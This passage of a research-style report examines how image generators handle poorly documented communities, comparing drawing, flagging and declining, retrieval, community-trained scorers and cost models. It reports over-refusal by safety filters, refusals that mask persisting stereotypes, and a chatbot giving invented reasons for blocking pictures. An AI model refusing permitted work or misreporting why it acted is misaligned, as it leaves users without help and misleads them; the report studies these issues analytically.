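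Refusals can also make a generator look better in tests. Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average stereotype score of the four generators in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, at 3.16 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for GPT Image 2. But its average left out the requests for which it returned no picture, many of which were about race. Dai and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report refusals beside the score and to compare generators on the prompts they answer.

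Datta and colleagues go further and call refusal a possible "fig leaf that obscures deeper representational failures". Refusals made the two commercial models appear careful about a stereotype that they still reproduced on request. The models consistently declined to say from a single photo whether a person was gay, but they often agreed to make a face look gay. The results were consistent enough that a program trained to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones was right 83% to 88% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

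This is evidence that refusals can hide a problem from people outside the company. It does not show that developers then work less on solving it. Refusals for lack of information might even have the opposite effect, if the developer counted them and published which subjects caused them.

Users whose requests are refused can easily find another tool that will generate the image. In these tests, the open models Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image produced an image for every neutral prompt, and Qwen also made every identity edit that Datta and colleagues requested. Competition may also influence the large companies. OpenAI relaxed its rules while rivals such as xAI were imposing fewer restrictions, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

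Generators that decline fewer requests are not necessarily more accurate. In *CulturalFrames*, people rated pictures from open models well below those from OpenAI and Google. If a commercial generator declined to draw canjeero, a teacher who switched to an open model could get a worse picture and no notice that it might be wrong. Users do switch tools, as the Rohingya participant did when the pictures were wrong, but the studies did not track where users went after a refusal.

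### When no image may be better

The case for declining is that a false picture can spread to people who never saw the app's warning. The teacher's pupils, for example, may reuse the picture from her worksheet with the same label. Declining is the only response that prevents this without relying on the user to read a warning and act on it.

There is some evidence that errors in pictures carry over into other material. Datta and colleagues gave the edited faces to language models without mentioning the edits, and asked for a short character sketch of each person. In the 28,472 sketches they collected, jobs in fashion and theatre appeared more often for the "gay" faces, and contact sports more often for the "straight" ones. The models described the "gay" versions of male-looking faces as jewellery designers and fashion stylists unusually often. The stereotype had passed from the prompt to the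 picture and then to the text, even though the language models never saw the prompt.

A picture of injera captioned as canjeero might mislead a language model in the same way, or a future image generator trained on it. This is plausible, but the experiment dealt with faces and with stereotypes that the language models probably already contained. It also did not test what human readers would believe.

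When Google suspended image generation, it chose no picture over a false one. The circumstances favoured that choice because the errors were numerous and embarrassing, and Google expected to correct them. Someone who needs a picture of a small community today cannot count on similar corrections.

Declining works less well when only one company does it, because a false picture from another tool may spread anyway. It therefore helps most when the user trusts the answer and does not look elsewhere, as a teacher in a hurry might.

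Gao and colleagues make a different recommendation for safety filters. When a filter is likely to be mistaken, they recommend that the tool mask the content, issue a warning or produce a modified picture instead of blocking it completely. Masking or a warning would work reasonably well for a request for canjeero, but a modified picture could show injera again.

### What carries over to missing information

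Nearly all of these refusals came from safety filters or from models trained to avoid harmful content. The exceptions are the prompts that Nano Banana 2 may have misread. None of the refusals were due to a lack of information, so the findings apply to a generator that declines with the message "we do not have information about this community" only where the reason for declining makes no difference.

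When a generator declines a request, the user gets no picture, whatever the reason. Declining for lack of data is also likely to involve a trade-off between caution and usefulness, since Shi and colleagues found a similar one for impossible edits. The detectors of missing information tested so far are imprecise, so they would probably cause many false refusals.

Those false refusals would be less evenly spread across communities. When a safety filter blocks requests about one group more often than another, the developer can treat the difference as a fault and correct it, as OpenAI seems to have done between DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5. But a detector of missing information is designed to respond to sparse data, so even a perfect one would decline most often for the communities with the fewest pictures. The developer could even out the rates only by obtaining better data or letting the generator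 draw more false pictures.

Generators would probably also decline inconsistently, because several of the detection methods depend on random noise or on a caption that may vary between attempts. A user who repeated the canjeero prompt after a refusal might then get an image of injera, and would have reason to think the system had solved the problem.

A generator that declines a request may also give the wrong reason. Some of the users studied by Gao and colleagues asked ChatGPT why it had blocked a picture, and either learned nothing or received an invented reason, because the language model had no information about what had triggered the filter. The same could happen with refusals due to a lack of data if one component detected the gap and another wrote the message. A Somali user who asked for a picture of canjeero might then be told that the request violated a policy. To avoid this, the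 detector would have to pass its reason to the language model along with its decision.

A message that accurately explains a refusal should weaken the suggestion that a group is improper to depict, but users have learned to associate refusals with forbidden content. Some may take "we do not have information about the Rohingya" as a polite way of avoiding a political subject, particularly if the same generator draws neighbouring groups. Only a study of users could show how common this interpretation is.

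A safety filter may rightly block an accurate picture, and improving the image model does not change that. A refusal for lack of information, however, is justified only while the picture would probably be wrong, so giving the model good photographs of canjeero could remove the reason to refuse.

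## Getting the missing information instead of declining

A generator that lacks information about canjeero could get that information instead of declining. The system can look the bread up before drawing, the user can upload photographs of it, or the developer can train the generator further on pictures that Somalis have chosen. Some of these methods have worked better in tests than others.

### Looking up a description

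The simplest method adds a description of the subject to the prompt. *Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for words such as "hangari", a Korean utensil. The system searches Wikipedia first, then the wider web if Wikipedia has too little. A language model turns the results into a more detailed prompt and scores it from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, historical background, purpose, visual detail and comparison with a well-known object. If the total is 40 or less, the model suggests improvements and revises the prompt, up to five times.

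The researchers took 25 terms from each of eight countries: China, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, the United States and Vietnam. They recruited 66 people who knew one of these cultures well to rank sets of four pictures made by Stable Diffusion 2, an older open generator. The average rank for cultural representation improved from 2.73 with the original prompts to 2.18 with the refined ones, where 1 is best. In direct comparisons the refined prompt won 61% of the time, a modest gain over the 50% expected from two equally good methods. Adding unrefined search results made pictures match their descriptions slightly worse than adding nothing, probably because the results contained irrelevant details.

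Terms that were rare in the captions of the generator's training pictures gained more than common ones, which is encouraging for canjeero. However, one of the five criteria, comparison with a well-known object, could cause trouble. The obvious comparison for canjeero is injera, and a generator given the word "injera" is likely to draw injera instead.

### Adding photographs

A photograph can show what a description leaves out. Thai, Khong and Le (2026), in *SAVIER*, compared the two using 50 prompts that each named one Vietnamese subject, such as a Cham tower, without describing it. Their system works in several steps:

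1. It collects Wikipedia passages and photographs of the subject in advance. A person checks a list of features that a correct picture should show, which the researchers use for scoring.
2. The generator draws a first picture from a prompt that *Culture-TRIP* has expanded.
3. A vision-language model describes the picture without seeing the prompt, so the name of the subject cannot influence the description.
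4. The same model compares this description with the user's request and the Wikipedia passages, and writes up to three corrections.
5. The generator draws again, using the corrected prompt and one or two of the photographs.

The researchers also tested a version that used the photographs but skipped the corrections. The table gives the average percentage of required features, weighted by importance, that appeared in the pictures.

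| Method | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Expanded prompt | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Expanded prompt and photographs | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Complete system | 69.6 | 67.3 |

The photographs account for most of the improvement over the expanded prompt, and the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. On FLUX, expanding the prompt appeared to move the pictures towards a neighbouring culture. Their relevance to China, scored automatically, rose from 2.54 out of 5 with the original prompts to 3.08, while their relevance to Vietnam stayed at 2.50.

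The complete system adds about 94 seconds per picture with SDXL and 119 with FLUX. It can also undo things that were right the first time. Compared with the expanded prompt alone, scores fell for eight of the 50 subjects with SDXL and ten with FLUX. A picture of a Vietnamese coffee filter dropped from 75 to 25. A vision-language model gave all the scores, so it is not yet known whether Vietnamese people would notice the same gains.

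### Search in commercial generators

Users ask for so many different subjects that some form of search is hard to avoid. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) extracted 31,537 distinct people, objects and other subjects from requests to a working image platform. Of these, 93.1% appeared in only one request. No training set could cover them all, and new ones keep appearing.

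The researchers then tested nine generators on 100 prompts that generators usually handle well and 651 that require outside information, such as a traditional carved dragon from Oaxaca in Mexico. An automatic judge scored the pictures from 0 to 100. All the generators averaged between 63 and 75 on the first group. The open generators fell to between 22 and 28 on the second group, while Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 65.3 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored almost as high as it had on the first. Wang and colleagues credit the search built into the commercial systems. Better training could explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that the 2025 error rates for cultural subjects are out of date for products that search.

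Searching for everything makes some pictures worse. The next table shows how Qwen-Image-2, a generator without built-in search, performed when the researchers added it.

| Type of prompt | No search | Search every time | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator already does well | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Needs reference pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Needs facts in words | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

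The selective version had an advantage because it also drew each picture without the search results and kept the better of the two. Even so, constant searching clearly did harm. Sometimes a web photograph replaced a detail the generator would have drawn correctly. In other cases, the generator copied the photograph's background and style along with the detail it needed.

Wang and colleagues reduce these problems in three steps. A language model first decides which gaps are important enough to search for, and makes at most three searches. It then selects the results that fill a gap with the least irrelevant material. Finally, it specifies what the generator should take from each picture, for example the shape and texture of the bread but not the plate. Their test for whether a search is worthwhile can be written as:

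average of [Q(prompt with search results) − Q(prompt alone)] ≥ ε

Q is the quality of the picture and ε is a small margin. The average covers all prompts that need the same piece of information. Whether looking something up helps depends on the generator, because one that has learned to draw canjeero no longer benefits from looking it up. In use, the system has to predict whether a search will help before running it, so it needs one of the imperfect signs, described earlier, that the generator lacks the information.

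Google's documentation shows that its products do not always search. Developers who use Nano Banana 2.1, the company's main fast image model, turn search on in their own code. According to The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models*, some of the models can search for text but not images. An app without image search could find a recipe for canjeero but still draw the bread incorrectly.

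Search can also repeat the errors in the training data, because both draw on the web. A search for a house in Uganda may return more of the grass-thatched huts that Ugandan raters objected to. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia and the web contain cultural biases, which their method can pass on to the prompt. If most photographs and descriptions of a community come from outsiders, a search may add detail to the outsiders' view.

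### Photographs and corrections from the user

Users can avoid unreliable search results by uploading their own photographs. The Vietnamese test suggests that even one or two can help a great deal. This works for a Somali user who has a picture of breakfast on their phone, but not for the teacher who has never seen canjeero. The photographs also improve only the images made for the person who uploaded them, so the next user has to provide their own.

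If the result is still wrong, the user can ask for changes. Google recommends refining pictures through conversation, but there is evidence that repeated editing can make cultural errors worse. Seo, Choi and colleagues (*Exposing Blindspots*, 2026) tested five open image editors on generated pictures of China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. They told each editor five times in a row to make the picture represent a particular subject in that country. People from the country then rated the original and the versions after one, three and five edits.

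The ratings fell sharply as edits accumulated. A standard automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt stayed level or rose slightly, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the decline. In related tests, the editors often changed colours or added a national symbol but left clothes and buildings unchanged. They also tended to turn pictures of other countries into drawings or paintings, while pictures of the United States still looked like photographs.

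The ratings combined cultural representation with general image quality, so the drop in ratings was not purely cultural. The instruction was also vague, and an editor might do better with a precise correction such as "make the bread smaller and thinner". But only someone who knows the subject can give that correction. Seo and colleagues point out that this puts the burden of fixing the errors on users.

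### Further training on a community's pictures

Training the generator on better pictures can correct an error for everyone who uses it. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues showed in *SCoFT* (2024) that this can be done without millions of pictures. For each of China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria, they recruited at least five people with long experience of living there. Each person contributed 20 to 30 captioned pictures, either their own or found through Google, for a total of 150 to 200 per country. The pictures covered subjects such as food, clothing and buildings in both traditional and modern life.

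A generator trained on so few pictures may memorise them. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty when a specific caption, such as one describing a woman who offers Chinese tea to another woman, led to a very different result from a general caption for the same photograph. They also used the generator's existing errors as examples of what to avoid. For each real photograph, the original generator drew five pictures with a similar layout. The training then moved new pictures towards the photograph and away from the old versions by minimising this error:

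L = max(d(new, real) − λ × d(new, old) + m, 0)

Here d is the difference between two pictures as measured by a neural network, λ sets how much the old pictures count, and m is a margin. The error reaches zero once the new picture is sufficiently closer to the photograph than to the old generator's version.

Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked pictures made with and without the training. The average rank for cultural representation, where 1 is best, improved from 3.07 for ordinary Stable Diffusion to 1.84 for the full method. A version with the memorisation penalty but without the comparison to old pictures averaged 2.56. The study started from an early version of Stable Diffusion, so a current generator would probably gain less on national cultures. The method could help more with communities that current generators still draw badly, but the study did not include any as small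 as the Rohingya.

The penalty reduced memorisation only a little, with the similarity between generated pictures and the training photographs falling from 0.84 to 0.81 on one measure. The remaining memorisation could be a serious problem in a small community, where people might recognise a neighbour's face in a generated picture. Another obstacle is that a community needs the company's cooperation to change a commercial model, though it can train an open one itself.

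### Scoring pictures by a community's own standard

Whichever method a developer uses, people from the community still have to judge the results, and they cannot look at every picture. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, a November 2026 paper from researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, describes a way to automate their judgement. The researchers worked with three disability organisations, which serve people with visual impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and people with dwarfism in the United States.

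Each organisation first assembled a library of 400 real photographs that showed how its members wanted to appear. It grouped the photographs into themes such as education and employment, described each one in detail and marked the parts that mattered. The researchers then chose 100 of the descriptions at random and had three generators draw each of them. A designated person from the organisation, the community lead, rated the 300 pictures from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The researchers used these ratings to train a small vision-language model, which they call a Community Scorer, to predict how the lead would rate a picture. Training took less than four hours on a single processor.

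To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and had the leads rate 90 to 120 of the resulting pictures. The table shows how closely each automatic score followed the lead's ranking. A value of 1 means the two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Community | Community Scorer | Same model, untrained | LLaVAScore | CLIPScore |
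|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual impairment, Kenya | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The Community Scorer did better in every community than LLaVAScore and CLIPScore, two general measures of how well a picture matches its prompt. Its advantage was statistically significant over the untrained model but not over LLaVAScore, perhaps because there were so few pictures. Performance levelled off at around 300 ratings. One community supplied fewer than that, and its scorer was unreliable.

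The scorers were more useful as filters than these moderate correlations might suggest. The researchers kept only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of the pictures the leads had rated 1 or 2, while the Community Scorers let through 20% to 50%, depending on the community. The Community Scorers also kept 69% to 90% of the pictures the leads had rated 4 or 5.

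A filter cannot add information that the generator lacks. If every candidate picture wrongly shows injera, a good filter rejects them all, and the system then has to search, flag or decline. That decision would at least rest on the judgement of someone who knows the subject, unlike a decision based on a captioning model with the same gaps as the generator.

These scorers also measure something broader than accuracy. The lead for the Kenyan organisation for visual impairment wanted to see students with their hands on their devices, learning alongside sighted classmates. Such a picture could get a high rating even if the braille device was imperfect, but it would have failed the strict checklists used by Johnson and colleagues. A similar scorer for Somali food might give a high rating to a warm family breakfast with the wrong bread, so a developer would need a separate check for the bread.

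### Relying on one rater

The researchers used a single rater because they regarded the lead as a representative rather than one opinion among many. The Kenyan organisation for visual impairment represents more than 3,000 learners. It began with a workshop for 16 people and consulted more than 50 others while producing and reviewing photographs. The lead spent three months on this work before rating any pictures. A majority vote among people recruited online would lack that authority and could overrule the best-informed person, as in the case of the Swiss lederhosen.

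The drawback is that the data no longer records disagreement within the community. If one of the Nigerian men in the eight-country evaluation had been the designated lead, the scorer might have learned to approve the portrait that the group's only woman found demeaning. Consultation reduces this risk, but the scorer still learns only from the lead's ratings.

The lead for visual impairment rated some pictures again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The scorer's agreement with the lead was 0.24 on the same scale. Many of the lead's changes were small, and in several cases the lead lowered a rating after noticing an error such as a blindfold. This check measured only one person's consistency, not whether other members would agree with the lead. Having several members rate a sample of the pictures would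 help to test that, and the organisation could still make the final decision.

The arrangement also depends on a community having an organisation that can speak for it. People with a particular disability often have a membership group that can do this. Somalis number in the millions and live in many countries, so it is much less clear who could approve a picture on their behalf.

### Generators built with communities

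Some communities may want control of the generator itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation* (Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy, 2025) describes a project with 18 members of Indigenous communities in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru. In early 2023, the participants tried to make pictures of themselves and their cultures with Midjourney, a commercial generator. They found the results stereotyped and inaccurate but liked being able to direct how they appeared.

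The team then began building offline generators for the participants, based on Stable Diffusion. Participants can train custom versions on material they choose, such as textile patterns, clothing and faces. They have shown some of the pictures in public exhibitions. Rauh and colleagues do not report how accurate the pictures are, so the project is better evidence that communities can direct such work than that the generators are accurate.

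Many of the obstacles were practical. Computers are designed for users with personal accounts and passwords, which made it hard to share data in the way the communities had agreed. Internet connections were often poor, and some participants viewed the pictures on small or broken phone screens. Running a generator on its own equipment gives a community more control, but it does not change the images a teacher elsewhere gets from ChatGPT.

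### Unpaid work and refused permission

All the methods that depend on communities take a lot of their time. The three disability organisations had paid contracts for three to four months of work. Few companies are likely to offer the same to every small community, and without payment, people would be volunteering to improve a commercial product. The leads' ratings may also become outdated, because they cover pictures from generators released in 2024 and 2025, and newer systems might make different mistakes.

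The photographs show identifiable people, including children. The contracts called for the organisations to publish their libraries, but each organisation decides who may have access and on what terms.

None of these methods is legitimate when a community has refused to be depicted. Search is a particular risk, because a system that searches the web whenever it lacks data would do so even when the data is missing because the community refused. To prevent this, the system would have to check for a refusal before searching, and do the same before using photographs that users upload.

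## Choosing between drawing, flagging and declining

Even after a search, it may be unclear whether a generator can draw canjeero correctly. Its developer has to decide how likely an error must be before the system adds a notice, and how likely before it declines. Engineers have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1950s, when C. K. Chow worked on machines that recognise printed characters. These machines sometimes do better to leave a character unread than to risk misreading it.

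Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), applies to classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. If an error has a penalty of 1, a refusal has a penalty of c and a correct answer has none, the classifier should answer only when the probability that its best guess is correct is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2, so the classifier should answer when that probability is above 0.8. If the penalty for refusing is higher, the classifier should answer at lower probabilities.

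Chow's rule has no middle option like a flag. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, added one for LookOut, a Microsoft assistant from the late 1990s that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked the user, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar. The cut-offs varied with the situation, so LookOut needed a higher probability to open the calendar when the user was concentrating on other work and would mind the interruption more.

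### A model of the costs

The same approach works for an image generator, using six quantities:

- p is the probability that the picture would be bad.
- H is the harm a bad picture does.
- B is the benefit of a good picture.
- R is the cost of declining.
- w is the cost of a notice, such as the doubt it casts on a good picture.
- a is the share of the harm that remains when a bad picture carries a notice.

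The expected cost of each response is then:

- Draw: pH − (1 − p)B
- Flag: paH + w − (1 − p)B
- Decline: R

A negative cost is a net benefit. Flagging is better than drawing silently when the harm that the notice prevents, p(1 − a)H, is greater than w. This happens when:

p > w / ((1 − a)H)

Declining is better than flagging when paH + w − (1 − p)B is greater than R. Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

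p > (R + B − w) / (aH + B)

To illustrate the model with invented values, suppose H = 10, B = 4, R = 2, w = 1 and a = 0.5. The system should then draw silently when p is below 0.20, flag when p is between 0.20 and about 0.56, and decline when p is higher.

| Probability of a bad picture | Cost of drawing | Cost of flagging | Cost of declining | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.6 | −2.1 | 2 | Draw |
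| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2 | Flag |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2 | Decline |

The result depends heavily on R. If refusals also erase a community or make depicting it seem improper, R should be higher. If R is 5 instead of 2, the system should decline only when p is above about 0.89.

A search can change the best response by lowering p, the probability of a bad picture. If looking up canjeero cuts p from 0.6 to 0.3, the best choice changes from declining, with a loss of 2, to flagging, with a loss of −0.3. The search is worthwhile if its delay and expense add less than 2.3 to the loss.

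Flagging helps only if people act on the notice, and the experiments on warnings suggest that people's responses vary greatly. With R back at 2, flagging is never the best response if more than about 77% of the harm remains after flagging. The system should then draw silently if p is at most (R + B) / (H + B), or about 0.43, and decline if p is higher. If B is 0 and H is 1, this formula reduces to Chow's rule.

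### When the probability is wrong

The model requires the true value of p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. If a generator estimates p at 0.1 for canjeero when the true value is 0.6, it will draw without flagging, with an expected loss of 4.4, when declining would have limited the loss to 2.

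Such mistakes are especially likely with unfamiliar subjects. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs near the boundary between two answers, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. The two correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A request for canjeero is closer to the novelty case, and a generator may draw injera instead with no sign of uncertainty. The estimate of p therefore has to come from a detector of missing information or from people who have judged similar pictures.

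*Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that when the probabilities contain errors, a separate threshold for each category works better than Chow's single threshold. Its tests used remote-sensing images that combined data from several sensors. A developer could similarly set different thresholds for food and faces if it had enough judged pictures of both.

How far to trust a detector depends on how often the generator gets that kind of subject wrong. The table shows the results for a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of bad pictures and wrongly stops 20% of good ones. It compares 1,000 requests about a poorly documented community, where 700 pictures would be bad, with 1,000 about a well-documented one, where 50 would be.

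| | Poorly documented | Well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Bad pictures stopped | 630 | 45 |
| Good pictures stopped | 60 | 190 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 9% | 81% |
| Bad pictures among those delivered | 70 of 310 (23%) | 5 of 765 (under 1%) |

For the well-documented community, an alarm raises p only from 0.05 to 0.19. That is still below the flagging threshold of 0.20, so the system should ignore the alarm and draw. For the poorly documented community, an alarm raises p to 0.91, and the system should decline. Even without an alarm, p is 0.23, so pictures that pass the detector should carry a notice.

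A developer deciding where to use this detector needs people who know the subjects to judge a sample of pictures of both popular and poorly documented ones. If the developer tested it only on popular subjects, most of its refusals would turn out to be mistakes, and the developer might switch it off for everyone. Testing only on poorly documented subjects might lead the developer to apply it everywhere and block many good pictures.

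### Effects on different groups

A threshold that reduces errors on average can still increase the gaps between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied classifiers that answered only when confident. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a misleading pattern that a model could learn. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss patients not yet treated.

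Declining the cases where the model was least confident raised average accuracy in all five datasets. But in a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy fell for the group on which the model already did worst. In a test on pairs of sentences, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model declined half of all cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

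The gaps grew because the models made many confident errors on the worst groups. A confidence threshold keeps those errors and removes uncertain answers, some of which are correct. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a common type of symmetric confidence distribution, declining the least confident cases lowers accuracy in any group where the model is wrong more than half the time. A generator that confidently draws injera when asked for canjeero could have the same problem, delivering the injera while declining some requests it might have fulfilled correctly.

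The researchers had more success when they trained models, using group labels, to reduce error in the group where it was highest. Accuracy then improved for every group as the models declined more cases. To perform equally well for every community, an image generator would need good pictures of each one, but it lacks them for the communities in question.

Later studies found similar disparities and proposed remedies. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) showed that the gaps can also widen when a model predicts a number, such as a patient's medical expenses, and that an unfair measure of uncertainty can cause this. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presented a method for adjusting an existing classifier to meet limits on both unfairness and refusals. In the paper's tests, a moderate number of refusals avoided the usual trade-off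 between accuracy and fairness. A developer could use a similar limit to even out refusals between communities.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) showed in *The Margin Knows the Background* why it is hard to refuse requests about different groups at equal rates. The rates are equal at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. A detector of sparse data doesn't meet this condition, because it is designed to score groups with little data differently.

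Their experiments used three vision-language models and grouped pictures by background, not by the people in them. On bird photographs, they compared measuring confidence by the gap between the model's top two scores with measuring it by the top score alone. The difference between the least-answered group and the average was 2.5 to 5.5 times as large with the gap measure. On a second collection, which covered 60 kinds of subject, the worst group's error rate was 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points higher with the top score alone. A developer therefore can't assume that a measure that was fairer in one test will be fairer for pictures of communities.

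In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted people in one standard dataset into groups that shared every recorded characteristic. They found that 37% of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. They argue that a classifier that declines when its confidence is below a threshold will decline most often for such small groups. When a group has too little data, their classifier instead uses evidence from broader groups, and it declines only when the evidence rules out every possible answer. This may work well for predicting income, but an image generator that used this method would repeat the original error, because it draws canjeero as injera when it treats canjeero as a typical flatbread from the region.

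Unequal refusals can also raise legal questions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines AI predictions used in lending and criminal justice under the UK's Equality Act 2010. It compares withholding uncertain predictions from the human decision-maker with showing them beside a yellow flag. An uncertainty threshold applied equally to everyone can amount to indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

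Sargeant and colleagues consider flagging easier to defend because the prediction remains available. They do not claim that it leads to better decisions, since a flag might prompt a biased lender to reject an applicant the model favoured. Not getting a picture of breakfast is much less serious than being refused a loan, and the study did not consider image generators. Still, a developer who declines requests about an ethnic group should be able to explain why a notice or better data would not have been enough.

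### Whose costs count

The harm H can fall on the person who requested the picture, the people it depicts and anyone who sees it later. Suppose the total of 10 is made up of 2 for the requester, 4 for the people depicted and 4 for later viewers. A developer who counts only the requester would set H at 2 and, with the other values unchanged, would find that drawing silently is best for any p below 1. A company that judges its generator only by customer satisfaction could reach this result without intending to ignore anyone.

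The effect of a notice also depends on who sees it. If the teacher's pupils get the picture without the notice, and the notice prevents only her share of the harm, 8 of the 10 units remain. That makes a = 0.8, above the 77% limit, so flagging is never the best response. Printing the notice on the picture might help, provided nobody crops it out.

An accurate picture of a Rohingya wedding may please both the person who requested it and Rohingya people who rarely see themselves depicted, and a refusal deprives them all of it. If a developer counts an image's harms to everyone but its benefits only to the requester, they will conclude too often that the generator should decline.

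The right values also depend on who is asking, because an error that a Somali user would spot and correct could do much more harm if a teacher passed it on to a class. The generator usually can't distinguish between the two.

### A history book and a fantasy novel

A picture's purpose may be easier to find out than the requester's identity. Kiden and colleagues asked workshop participants how they would judge images for a history book and for a fantasy novel. Participants with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test, partly because the intended use matters. Cost models can take intended use into account. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies by input, and H can vary in the same way.

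The next table changes only H and keeps the other invented values.

| Use | H | Draw below | Decline above | Best response at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 3 | 0.67 | 0.91 | Draw |
| Classroom worksheet | 10 | 0.20 | 0.56 | Flag |
| History book | 20 | 0.10 | 0.36 | Decline |

Readers take an illustration in a history book as evidence of how people lived, so showing the wrong bread is an error. A novelist can invent a bread or combine several, but a novel can still demean people. If its villains have recognisably Rohingya faces and clothes, calling the setting imaginary does little to reduce the harm. The lower value of H is reasonable for factual errors but much less so for demeaning portrayals.

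A history publisher might have an expert who checks every illustration. A flagged draft could then be more useful than a refusal, because the notice would show the expert where to look.

The generator could prompt requesters for the picture's purpose. Any requester can answer that, unlike a question about what canjeero looks like. However, some would learn to answer "a fantasy novel" to avoid a refusal, and a picture made for a novel can later be used in a lesson.

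### Putting the harms on one scale

The model adds up harms and benefits as if they shared a unit. Many people would object that a user's convenience and a community's dignity can't be compared like that. Participants in workshops held by Kiden and colleagues said that parts of culture can't be measured, and that relying too much on numbers could "rig" an assessment against what a community feels.

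The later ratings support them. Scores for accuracy, stereotyping and emotional response were not strongly correlated, so none could substitute for the others. Irish raters gave pictures of families fairly positive emotional scores and laughed at some of them, but in discussion one complained that the pictures made it seem the Irish did nothing but drink. A developer who estimated H from the emotional scores would have missed this complaint.

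Adding up benefits and harms also hides who gains and who loses. Millions of slightly useful pictures could outweigh a serious harm to a few thousand people, who might get none of the benefit.

A developer who refuses to assign numbers still makes the comparison, because, as Horvitz notes, thresholds set by hand imply underlying values. With the other values in the example unchanged, drawing without flagging when p is 0.9 implies that a bad picture does at most about 2.2 units of harm, about half the benefit of a good one. If the developer writes that figure down, the people depicted have a specific number to dispute.

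According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), in August the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its guidelines for model behaviour. A developer applying a general principle like this to pictures would still have to decide how likely an error must be before telling the user about it.

Setting a limit on errors or refusals partly avoids the problem of weighing them on a common scale. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a model that answers as many requests as possible while keeping the error rate among its answers below a target, so nobody has to decide how bad a refusal is compared with an error. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) instead limits the share of requests the model refuses. A community could help set either limit for pictures of itself without having to measure its dignity in the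 same units as a user's convenience.

The two limits can conflict. Suppose a community wanted no more than 10% of delivered pictures to be bad and no more than 30% of requests to be declined. If 700 of 1,000 pictures would be bad, the generator could decline only 300 requests and would have to deliver the other 700 pictures. Only 300 of the 1,000 would be good, so at least 400 of those delivered would be bad, even with a perfect detector. To meet both limits, the generator would have to draw the community better.

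## Communities that withhold their data

Image generators usually need more pictures of a community to draw it better, and some communities do not want to provide them. Others object to any picture of certain subjects, however good.

### Reasons for refusing

Some communities restrict the use of certain images even among their own members. Okely explains in *The problem with AI generated images* that the traditional body markings of Aboriginal Australians hold sacred knowledge and are unique to each language group, and that strict rules govern their design and use. Other rules determine who may share certain stories or paint in certain styles. A generator that accurately reproduced a restricted marking might do more harm than one that put random lines on a face.

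Artists may also withhold their work because they fear losing income. *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks* (Guenzler, 2025) quotes the Wanyi and Kalkadoon artist Kylie Hill, who objected that AI-generated "Aboriginal artwork" on Adobe Stock, an online picture marketplace, was "taking money away from real artists". An artist in her position has little reason to supply better training pictures, since they would help the generator compete with her.

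Past misuse makes some communities wary of sharing their data. Hellmann (2025), in *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias*, describes how European photographers in the late nineteenth century staged studio portraits of Māori and provided props to make the sitters look like "authentic" natives. Colonial images like these survive in digital archives and online museum collections, often without any explanation of how they were made.

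Some communities claim the right to control data about themselves, whatever its use, much as a family decides who may copy its photo albums. This is the broadest reason for withholding data, because the community does not have to show that a picture is sacred, harmful or wrong.

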